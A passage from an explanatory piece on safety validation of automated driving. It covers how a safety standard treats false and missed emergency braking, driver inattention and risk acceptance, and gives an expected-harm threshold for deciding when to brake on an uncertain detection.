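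The standard treats false braking as a hazard. The 2019 version gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle, and includes an annex on setting an acceptable false alarm rate. Its table of contents lists no matching annex for missed braking. The later version of the example bases the false alarm limit on the rate of rear-end collisions among human drivers. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* explains that developers can make this limit stricter with a safety factor, and can adjust for rear-end collisions that followed justified braking by a human.

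Missed braking still falls within the standard. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) stress that failures to act, such as not slowing down, make up an important share of hazardous behaviour. They also criticise the standard for never defining "hazardous behaviour", although several of its central terms depend on it.

A developer also can't simply assume that an attentive driver will make up for missed braking. ISO (2022) covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver's lack of attention. In one of its scenarios, harm occurs because the car steers wrongly, the driver isn't watching and the camera meant to detect inattention fails. Uber's car had a camera facing the operator, but nothing that warned her in real time.

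The standard allows a remaining risk on several grounds. One is a positive risk balance, under which a system should prevent more harm than it causes. Another is that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) recommends giving each hazard its own acceptance criteria and validation targets. Separate limits are useful because a car that never brakes would meet any limit on false braking.

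But separate limits don't tell a car what to do when it is unsure about one particular object. A simple approach is to compare the expected harm. If p is the probability that the hazard is real, M the harm that braking would prevent and F the harm of braking for nothing, the car should brake when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

If failing to brake for a pedestrian is 100 times as harmful as a needless hard stop, the car should brake once the probability that a pedestrian is ahead exceeds about 1%. With a motorcycle close behind, a needless hard stop is more harmful, so the required probability is higher. This probability is hard to estimate because a detector's anomaly score isn't a probability, and an estimate of 2% when the true figure is 0.1% would make the car brake when it shouldn't.
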